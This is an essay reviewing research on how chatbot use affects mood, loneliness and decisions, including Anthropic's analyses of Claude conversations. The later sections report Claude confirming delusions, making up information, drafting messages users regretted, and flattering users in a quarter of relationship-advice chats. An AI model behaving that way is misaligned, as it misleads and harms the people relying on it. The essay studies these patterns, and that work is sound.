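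The diary study by van der Wal and colleagues collected far more data on each person, an average of 92 entries, and its results were more negative. For 60% of the teenagers, more time on social media went with lower scores on at least two of the three outcomes (happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends) and no gain on the third. For another 14%, more time went with a higher score on one outcome and a lower score on another.

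Some of the effects counted as negative were very small. The average effect on happiness was −0.08 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a person's day-to-day ups and downs. From the spreads the study reports, that is roughly one point lower on the 100-point scale for about an hour and a half of extra use. The cutoff for a negative effect was 0.05, half the cutoff Beyens and colleagues used. That difference alone would put more teenagers in the negative group.

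Van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the choice of platforms also mattered, and in a further analysis they estimated the average effects of each platform.

| Platform | Happiness | Self-esteem | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

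Time on WhatsApp was associated with feeling closer to friends, and time on YouTube with feeling less close. Many studies of "screen time" add these minutes together, which hides the difference. The associations in the table don't establish cause, since a teenager who spends the day with friends may message them more and watch fewer videos.

Two other studies used the same 479 teenagers. *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares the 17% who were clinically depressed with the rest. The two groups posted equally often and spent as much time scrolling, but the depressed teenagers reported feeling twice as insecure. A log of posts and scrolling time would have shown no difference between the groups. *From days to months* examines stress over days, weeks and months, and reports that the effect of social media accumulates.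 If that is right, a study based only on questions about the past hour will underestimate the effect.

### Play records joined to surveys

Games companies keep detailed records of when people play, but rarely share them. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) obtained such records from two companies for *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*. Electronic Arts emailed players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, and Nintendo of America emailed players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, inviting them to a survey about how they had felt over the past two weeks. The companies then supplied play records for the same two weeks, linked to the surveys by a scrambled identifier so that the researchers never learned who the players were.

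People who had played more felt slightly better. Those who played ten more hours over the two weeks had well-being that averaged 0.10 standard deviations higher in the first game and 0.06 higher in the second. The standard deviation now measures the typical spread between people. Some health researchers consider half a standard deviation the smallest improvement that patients notice. To reach it, an *Animal Crossing* player would need to play about 80 more hours over the two weeks, or nearly six more hours a day. Play time explained about 1% of the differences in well-being.

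Players also estimated their own play time, and their estimates were as inaccurate as the review by Parry and colleagues would suggest. In *Plants vs. Zombies*, estimated hours showed no clear link with well-being, although logged hours did. In *Animal Crossing*, estimated and logged hours gave almost the same result. The logs were also imperfect, because people leave a game running while they do something else, so the companies could not always tell when a player had stopped. The researchers also had to merge some sessions that overlapped.

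The study's greatest weakness was that its respondents may not have represented all players. Only 0.21% of invited *Plants vs. Zombies* players and 1.75% of invited *Animal Crossing* players completed the survey, and players whom gaming made miserable may have been less likely to respond. Because each player answered only once, the study also couldn't show whether playing made people feel better or people played more when they felt good.

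Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, followed up with a study of 38,935 players of seven games, using three surveys two weeks apart to test whether players who played more than usual in one period felt different in the next. An extra hour a day was associated with a change of 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of feelings (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and of −0.04 points on an 11-point scale of life satisfaction (−0.15 to 0.09). The researchers estimated that the average player would have to play ten hours a day more than usual to notice a difference in how they felt.

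Why people played mattered more. When players enjoyed a game and played because they wanted to, their life satisfaction two weeks later tended to be higher, by 0.18 points for each point on the seven-point motivation scale. Feeling pressured to play seemed to be linked to lower well-being, but that result was less certain. A record of start and end times doesn't show these motives.

Although the logs of play were complete, the near-zero effect of play time depends on an assumption about the players who stopped answering the surveys. Only about 29% of those who answered the first survey also answered the third, and those who left had been less satisfied with their lives at the start. Playing more appeared to improve well-being when Vuorre and colleagues assumed that the missing players felt worse than the model predicted, and to reduce it when they assumed those players felt better than predicted.

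The latest of these studies is *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, by Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025). They recruited 703 American adults through a survey site instead of a company's mailing list, and obtained records of more than 140,000 hours of play across 150 Nintendo Switch games. Hours played in the past two weeks didn't predict life satisfaction, current mood, symptoms of depression or general well-being. Ballou and colleagues note that their estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small effect. They also tested playtime over periods from one hour to one year before the survey, and concluded that play is unlikely to have meaningful effects lasting more than two hours.

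Players who thought that gaming supported the rest of their lives, such as their work, relationships and daily routines, did report better well-being. This evidence is limited because the questionnaire was new and untested, and because players answered both questions in the same survey, so a good mood may have made both answers more positive.

Even the records of a whole console were incomplete, because Nintendo supplied data only for games that it or its close partners publish. This left out 37% of the time participants spent on the Switch. Switch players also used 1.8 other gaming platforms on average, so someone with no logged play in a given week may have been playing on another device every night.

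Researchers needed logs to correct people's estimates of how long they play or scroll, and surveys to show that hours of use are not a good measure of harm.

### What carries over to AI assistants

AI companies could likewise use logs to measure how much and when people use their products, and ask people how they are. The game studies show that a company can link its logs to people's answers without revealing their identities to researchers. They also show that a log covers only a person's use of one company's products, which is also true of AI assistants.

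Hours of use will probably be a poor warning sign for AI assistants too. There is even less reason to expect a steady relationship between time spent and effects, because the importance of a conversation has little to do with its length. Marta's 15-minute conversation about whether her new tablet causes headaches could affect her health more than a year of using the assistant to tidy up letters.

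The biggest difference is that chat logs contain text. A screen-time log would show only that Marta had the assistant open for 40 minutes, whereas the chat log shows that she asked about a letter, a tablet and a quarrel. In the diary study, separating WhatsApp from YouTube revealed links in opposite directions. A company could likewise separate topics within one assistant, and might find that drafting letters and discussing quarrels have different effects. The text may also hint at motives, which the game researchers could learn only by asking.

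But people write to an assistant to get something from it, and they may not mention how they feel. Labeling chats also takes interpretation, unlike counting minutes, so the labels can be wrong. Text makes privacy harder to protect, too. A scrambled identifier works well for a player whose record is a list of start and end times, but Marta's messages could still identify her because they describe her landlord, her medicine and her sister.

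Another difference is how often people use the product. The teenagers in the study by Beyens and colleagues had used social media in the hour before 68% of their surveys, which made it easy to compare moments with and without it. A random prompt has only a 4% chance of reaching Marta during a session. Linking each prompt to any session in the past hour would raise the share of usable prompts to about 20%, because 190 of her 960 waking minutes on the day described earlier fell during a session or in the hour after one. The log can supply the session times, so she wouldn't have to remember them.

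With five prompts a day for two weeks, that gives 14 answers soon after use and 56 at other times. If the answers are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(1/14 + 1/56) ≈ 0.30

standard deviations of her mood. An effect of 0.1, which is about the size of those in the diary study, would be invisible in Marta's own data. Averaged over 100 people like her, the standard error falls to 0.03, and the effect would show. Splitting her sessions into three topics would leave fewer than five answers for each, so most of the benefit of having text would come from studying large groups. Collecting prompts for longer would sharpen the estimate for Marta herself, but only if the assistant went on affecting her in the same way, and the teenagers' results from one half-year to the next give little reason to count on that.

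## Emotional tone in Claude chats, and mood days or weeks later

A company can try to judge how people feel from the text of their chats. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a large-scale analysis of Claude conversations, reports that the tone of people's messages became slightly more positive as they chatted. Researchers have used randomized trials to test the separate question of whether chatting also makes people feel better, and for how long.

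### How Anthropic measured tone

The researchers started with a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations that people on Claude's free and Pro plans held between April 6 and April 18, 2025. One classifier removed requests for written content, such as blog posts and stories. Another kept only "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges in which someone wanted interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Marta's late-evening chat about the quarrel with her sister would probably have been included as interpersonal advice.

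Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes how the company measured changes in emotional tone during conversations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, rated users' messages as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to +1 and compared the user's first three messages in each conversation with the last three. They included only conversations with at least six user messages, so the two sets never overlapped.

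On average, users' tone became slightly more positive in conversations about coaching, counseling, companionship and interpersonal advice. The researchers excluded roleplay because they had too few examples. Most often, tone didn't change within a conversation, and large changes in either direction were uncommon. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. That is reasonable, within limits, because this method should have detected it if Claude had often led people to express increasing despair during a conversation.

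Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis covers the language people used, not their emotional states. The researchers had no long-term data and didn't follow individual users, so they couldn't study dependence on Claude. The six-message minimum also excludes from the comparison anyone who found the first replies upsetting and left after four messages.

According to a footnote, people may also describe what is wrong in their early messages and then discuss it in more neutral language. Suppose Marta starts by describing the quarrel and ends by asking for a shorter apology. If the classifier rates her opening messages as negative (−0.5) and her closing ones as neutral (0), her conversation counts as an improvement of 0.5, even if she is just as upset as before.

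The classifier also makes ordinary mistakes. It matched the published labels on 67.6% of a sample of tweets sorted into positive, negative and neutral. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but the habit of stating the problem first pushes most conversations in the same direction.

Even a perfect rating of tone could be a poor guide to how someone is doing. The Anthropic instructions ask the model to ignore the subject of the messages and rate only how people express themselves. For example, the model should rate a user who writes of feeling peace when thinking about death as positive. This measures tone consistently, but a conversation that moved from distress to that message would count as an improvement.

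### When tone and feeling come apart

The tone of what Marta types, her mood when she closes the app, and her mood days or weeks later are easy to confuse. The log contains only her text. Even if researchers ask her about her mood at both later points, they need a comparison group to tell whether the chat affected it, because people who open an assistant when they are upset will often feel better later whatever they do.

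In Heffner, Qin and colleagues' 2025 study, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, 334 people each had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on randomly chosen topics, while 193 others wrote short journal entries on the same set of topics. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each topic, and a language model scored the tone of their writing.

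When the topic was negative, such as a time they had felt depressed, people's messages to the chatbot became more positive during the conversation. When the topic was positive, such as gratitude, their messages became slightly more negative. We would expect this if people begin with an emotional account and then move on to plainer details, so it supports the warning in Anthropic's footnote. Heffner and colleagues put more weight on the chatbot's influence. They suggest that people gradually matched its tone, which was usually more positive than their own. That could explain why messages about negative topics became more positive, but it doesn't readily explain why messages about positive topics became more negative.

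Tone did partly predict how people felt. The researchers fitted a formula to the tone of the chatbot users' messages, then used it to predict the journal writers' average happiness. The predictions correlated at 0.47 with the actual ratings, so they accounted for about 22% of the variation in happiness between people.

People were also happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, especially the most negative ones. Part of this difference may be due to time, because someone who wrote about hurt feelings rated their happiness after about a minute, while someone who discussed them with the chatbot did so after about five.

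People sometimes notice that the tone of their messages differs from how they feel. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw an automated analysis of the emotions in their own messages. Four of them said it didn't match what they had felt.

A small trial shows how far emotional tone in chats and later mood can diverge. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, randomly assigned 45 university students to one of three ways of learning mindfulness skills over 30 days. One group used a website with text and videos. Another had the same material and a general chatbot. The third had a chatbot that also led them through structured exercises based on dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage their emotions. Students chose one of five emojis to show their mood before and after practice, and software compared the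 tone of the first and last messages they wrote in each session. The 42 who finished also completed questionnaires at the start and end of the trial.

| Average change | Website | General chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of messages during a session (scale of 0 to 10) | no chat | +1.59 | +4.28 |
| Mood shown by emoji during a session (scale of 0 to 10) | +0.31 | +0.14 | +0.61 |
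| Mindfulness score over 30 days (higher is better) | −0.33 | +5.54 | +3.36 |
| Difficulty managing emotions over 30 days (lower is better) | −6.27 | −8.46 | −7.14 |

Only the difference in tone between the chatbots was statistically significant. The questionnaires did not show the large mood advantage for the structured chatbot that an analyst would have inferred from the text alone. Students who had only the website improved about as much as the others at managing their emotions.

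Software errors are an unlikely explanation, because the software's scores agreed closely with those of two human readers. The structured exercises may have encouraged people to finish on an upbeat note. But the trial can't rule out a real difference in mood, because the two chatbot groups had only 13 and 14 students, and a choice of five emojis can miss a small change.

### Relief that fades by the next day

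Asking people how they feel at the end of a chat avoids the problems of scoring text, but the answer can still be a poor guide to how they will feel later in the week.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. In one trial, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after they talked to the chatbot and by 7.1 after they talked to a stranger, but rose by 4.9 after they sat and did nothing.

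Asking about loneliness beforehand might have influenced the later answers, so the researchers ran another trial in which they asked about it only at the end. Average loneliness was 25.6 among people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among people given a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units, so the relief doesn't seem to come from asking twice.

De Freitas and colleagues had people chat for 15 minutes a day for a week to see whether the relief would build up. Among the 314 who completed all seven days, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, and it fell after the chat every day. A control group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Their loneliness fell by 1.42 points a day over the week, compared with 0.92 in the chatbot group. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions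 as caring, which would be a case of reactivity.

The scores are only a rough guide, but most of the six-point relief had probably gone within a day. People in the chatbot group started their sessions with an average loneliness score of 36.6, while the control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. By their next chat, then, people in the chatbot group appear to have been no less lonely than people who had never chatted.

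A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested directly for a lasting change. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, all the students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

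Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but two weeks of chatting did not make them less lonely than the journal writers. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and about 2% in each of the other groups. In the earlier trial, a chatbot and a stranger gave almost equal relief after 15 minutes, but in this one texting a stranger helped more over two weeks.

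Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so an analyst who scored the transcripts for warmth would also have wrongly expected the chatbot to help more. Li's team suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students showed less empathy toward Sam than toward another student.

Petrova (2026) explains in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students paired with another student met their partner briefly in person before they started texting, and a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. Some of the benefit may have come from the prospect of a real friendship, which a chatbot can't offer. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, which left limited room for improvement, but texting with another student still made a measurable difference.

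### Three weeks with a companion, a month with a warmer chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished the study answered questionnaires on loneliness and social health, including satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

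This is weak evidence that Replika has no effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison of the two averages has a standard error of

√(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on users' own opinions of whether a chatbot has helped their social lives. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships and social interactions, but seeing it as more humanlike was not significantly linked to their scores for social health.

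*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects users in a much larger trial. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal representation of the text. Adding it made the chatbot act as if it wanted a relationship with the user, with more humor, simulated emotion and claims about its own life. Subtracting it made the chatbot more formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

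Participants reported their mood just before and just after each chat. They felt about 2.5 points more positive, on a 100-point scale, after chatting with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. This effect faded, as mood after a warm chat declined by 0.12 points per session.

At the end of the month, the researchers compared people's emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, a combined score for loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

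Both groups used a chatbot, so the zero shows only that a warm one did no more for emotional health than a cold one, not that a month of talking to AI does nothing. To compare regular use with almost none, Kirk and colleagues used a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. People who had discussed personal matters every weekday had about the same emotional health as this group, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.07). This comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

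In the main trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed personal matters for a month finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, range 0.01 to 0.11). This result may surprise a company that expects emotional support to be the use that helps people most.

Kirk and colleagues also found that, over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending, a sign of attachment, even though they liked the chatbot less. Outside a trial, some of these people might keep coming back, and a company that saw only their visits could mistake this for satisfaction.

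### What brief relief is worth

A defender of companion chatbots could reply that relief is worth having even if it doesn't last, just as a painkiller that wears off overnight still spares someone an evening of pain. Schoenberger's piece on the De Freitas study quotes Hermann, a marketing professor, who values the study as causal evidence that companions can "reliably deliver momentary relief from loneliness".

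The size of this benefit depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a daily chat lowers Marta's loneliness by six points. If the effect lasts for one of her 16 waking hours, her average loneliness over the day falls by 6/16, or about 0.4 points. If it lasts for eight hours, the average falls by 3 points. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from ratings taken just before and after a chat, but they could if they also asked her to rate her loneliness at random times during the rest of the day.

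An average can also understate the value of relief that comes at a bad moment. At 22:15, a small improvement might help Marta fall asleep or keep her from sending her sister an angry message.

In the UBC trial, texting with another student also eased negative mood, according to Petrova, and it reduced loneliness. If Marta chats with Claude instead of calling a friend, she might therefore get the same relief that evening but miss the longer-term benefit. That loss is smaller for people with nobody to call. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might be valuable for people with fewer chances to socialize than students have, such as elderly adults.

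Brief relief has value even if loneliness returns the next day, but it would be wrong for a company to tell users that an assistant makes them less lonely just because they feel better when they close it. 404 Media quotes Li as saying that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard", and she compares the effect to eating candy.

### Assigned chats and chosen ones

These trials are all limited as evidence about ordinary use because participants chatted at the researchers' request, whereas Marta opens the assistant because she has just quarreled with her sister. Some participants didn't choose the subject either. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gave 992 people a different topic about relationships on each of five days, and the chatbot opened the conversation.

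This difference could hide benefits, since people who feel fine at the time of a daily session have little distress to relieve. It could also hide harm if the few people prone to unhealthy use barely affect a trial's average.

There is evidence that people who choose to use a chatbot in a certain way differ from people assigned to use it that way. Phang and colleagues found more emotional conversations in ChatGPT's logs among people who used voice mode than among people who typed. They found no clear difference of this kind in the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT (also reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025), where the researchers decided who would use voice. People looking for an emotional conversation had probably been choosing voice, which would explain the pattern in the logs.

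A follow-up to the Replika trial suggests that few participants would have chosen to use a companion app on their own. Four weeks after the trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they had continued the activity. Of the 65 who had chatted with Replika, 14 said yes, compared with 40 of the 65 who had played word games. This is some evidence against the fear that companion apps quickly become a habit. But it also means that the trial's average result mostly describes people who had little interest in using a companion, and is much less informative about those who seek one out.

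Logs cover people who chose to chat, but they don't show how those people would have fared otherwise. A company could combine some of the strengths of logs and randomized trials by letting consenting users open the assistant whenever they liked, randomly giving them a warmer or cooler version, and asking how they were doing a month later. That would measure the effect of warmth on people who want to talk to an assistant, although it couldn't show how they would have fared without one.

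## Advice acted on after the chat: Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

People ask AI assistants whether to take a job, see a doctor or leave a partner, and they usually act on the answer outside the chat, where the assistant can't record it. In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study of how often Claude might lead people toward false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions they would regret. They examined 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025.

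### How a model rated the conversations

The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. They looked for conversations that could contribute to any of these problems.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that had little relevance to the question, such as requests for code. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines the rates of severe distortion in Anthropic's summary of the study with rates calculated from the paper's counts.

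| Potential distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Value judgments | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |

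Distortion of actions is the rarest problem at the severe level but the most common once moderate cases are included, probably because a single conversation seldom covers several areas of someone's life.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. Two of Marta's three sessions, the ones about the tablet and her sister, were on the riskier topics.

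These rates are approximate. To check the ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for one of the three distortions, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

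### Potential and harm

Sharma and colleagues measured what they call "disempowerment potential". They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands an illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves and what the patient wants.

The researchers couldn't observe the equivalent for Claude's users. For privacy reasons they analyzed each transcript separately, and a transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did next. In one pattern, people had Claude write romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. They seemed to send the messages as written, since they kept returning for the next one. But the messages and any replies went through another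 app, so they were sent and received outside the transcript. Resigning from a job or ending a relationship after a chat also happens outside it.

A conversation with severe potential may do no harm. Someone who lets Claude write a breakup message may be glad to have sent it. Harm can also follow a conversation rated "none", for example if the user misapplies accurate information. The rates of potential therefore can't be used as an upper or lower limit on how many people come to harm.

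### What returning users reported

Sometimes people told Claude what had happened. The researchers looked for such reports in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and called the distortion "actualized" if the text contained evidence that it had occurred.

For actions, a conversation counted only if the user said they had done something because of Claude and either regretted it or felt it didn't reflect their own judgment. The classifier flagged 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270. Many of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some said they had been blocked or rejected, or that a conflict had grown worse.

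Actualized distortion of beliefs was more common, occurring in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some users had come to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most users still held their beliefs.

The researchers found no actualized cases for value judgments, but such cases would be hard to find in a transcript. For one to appear, a user would have to adopt a moral view from Claude, later realize that it wasn't really their own, and come back to say so.

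These differences don't reliably show which distortion is most common. A change of belief can appear in the chat as it happens, such as when a user writes "you've opened my eyes", but a regretted action happens outside the chat and is logged only if the user returns to report it.

### Why most regret leaves no trace

Suppose Claude drafts Marta's apology to her sister in a tone that isn't Marta's. She sends it, her sister finds it cold, and Marta wishes she had written it herself. If she returns to the same conversation and says so, the study can count her. If she tells only a friend, the log contains just her request and Claude's draft, as it would if the apology had worked or if she had never sent it.

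Suppose 1,000 people regret sending a message that Claude wrote. Perhaps 300 of them blame Claude's advice, while the rest blame themselves or the other person. Of the 300, perhaps 60 tell Claude, 40 of them in the conversation that contains the draft. If the classifier recognizes 30 of those 40, the study finds 3% of the cases of regret.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower. The real numbers could also change while harm stayed the same. If a new version of Claude asked people how things had gone, twice as many might report regret, and harm would appear to have doubled.

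In the study, about 13,170 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's actions, and about 270 of them, or 2%, contained a report of a regretted action. In the other 98%, the user may have regretted acting on the advice, been pleased with the result, or done nothing. The share of all 13,170 conversations that led to a regretted action could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

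Sharma and colleagues say that their estimates of actualized cases are probably a lower bound. That holds if the reports are true and the classifier has classified them correctly, but neither is certain. A man whose girlfriend leaves him after he sends a scripted message may blame the script when she had already decided to go. The classifier also has only one person's account to go on when it labels a belief as false, so it may mislabel the belief of someone who really is being followed.

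If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of the 13,170 conversations, it would produce about 130 false reports, nearly half of the 270. The researchers tested it on only a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many while they were searching for those examples. This is reasonable evidence against a high error rate, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1%. Anthropic (2026), which describes the same analysis system, warns that a poorly worded question can lead the system to put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats.

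Surveys that ask people directly give much larger figures. Uswitch, a British comparison service, found that 23% of AI users said wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). PBS News' *take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% of American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice.

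Both are commercial surveys, and they cover any bad advice, including factual errors. They also count people, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations. If each conversation had a 0.018% chance of a reported regret, someone who had 500 conversations would have about a 9% chance of at least one. But the risk is uneven. Anthropic found that these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on emotionally charged decisions.

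Usage logs miss good outcomes too. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an American freelancer told an interviewer that Claude had helped them get a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of misdiagnosis. The original chat might contain only a list of symptoms and a suggestion to see a specialist.

### Thumbs-up ratings

Sharma and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive, and the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

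Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have taken on values that weren't their own or to have acted against their own judgment, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

This split follows largely from the definitions. An action or value judgment counts as actualized partly because the user regrets it, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. But a false belief can count as actualized when the user thanks Claude for revealing the truth. The result for values is less certain than the others because the researchers found no confirmed examples to test that classifier on.

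A company that relied on thumbs-down clicks to detect harm would therefore miss users who were misled but satisfied, and would learn about regretted actions mainly from users who had already complained in words. Users may also rate a response before they see its effects. Marta might give the draft a thumbs up at 22:25, when it looks like a solution, and not hear from her sister until the next day.

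Ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and most people never do. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI to draft a message, and 50 of them click thumbs up that evening. Over the next week, 400 regret sending the message, but only four come back to click thumbs down. The ratings would be 93% positive even though 40% of the users had regrets.

Ratings and risk can rise together. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations, especially after May 2025. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the product was improving. Sharma and colleagues can't say why the potential rose. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude. Or, as Claude improved, people may have had fewer technical failures to complain about, which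 would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

Ratings can also influence how future models behave, because companies use human feedback to train preference models, which score possible replies. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the replies this model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The scores were therefore less worrying than the raw thumbs-up data, but they didn't steer Claude away from such replies either.

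### Linking one user's conversations

If Marta reported her regret the next day in a new conversation, the study would probably miss it. Only conversations rated moderate or severe were checked for actualized cases, and the new chat might not contain enough of Claude's advice to get either rating. Linking each user's conversations would solve this, but it would somewhat reduce users' privacy. It would also show whether the 270 reports came from 270 people or far fewer, and whether someone was asking about the same relationship every night. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that build up over time.

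Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, linked about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users. They found that people quickly settled into stable ways of writing to the chatbot, and how much they explored early on was strongly correlated with whether they kept using it.

Linking a user's chats would reveal the complaint Marta made in a new chat, but not the one she made to a friend. If she stopped using the assistant, the linked chats wouldn't show whether its advice had ruined a relationship or solved her problem.

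### Asking a week later

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that about 6% of conversations in a sample from March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance. In 25% of those about relationships, Claude was too ready to agree with the user or praise them. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts don't show how people acted on the guidance, and suggests using its AI interviewing tool to ask them. According to Anthropic's privacy notice, the tool already collects account data along with people's answers, so linking an answer to earlier advice should be technically possible.

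Researchers can learn more about whether people act on advice by asking them later, as the UK government's AI Security Institute did. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them answered further questions. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Even among those who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had.

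People who followed the advice were more likely to say it had made them feel better. But people in the control group who followed tips about their hobbies said so just as often, and the two groups didn't differ in well-being at the follow-up. By then, between 6% and 8% of participants had developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, with similar rates in every group. A company that followed up only the advice seekers might have credited the advice with making people feel better, or blamed it for the symptoms.

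The trial is a limited guide to ordinary use because it relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. A later version covers 6,474 people and three AI models, with similar results, according to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ.

Follow-up studies can also find benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a specialized chatbot reduced people's distress and that the improvement lasted. Among those who answered a week later, 55.7% of the chatbot users said they had gained a sudden insight, compared with 22.8% of a control group that only completed a survey.

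A company could start with three short questions, sent a week after someone asks for advice:

- Did you do what the assistant suggested, do something else, or leave things as they were?
- Knowing what you know now, would you make the same choice?
- What has happened since?

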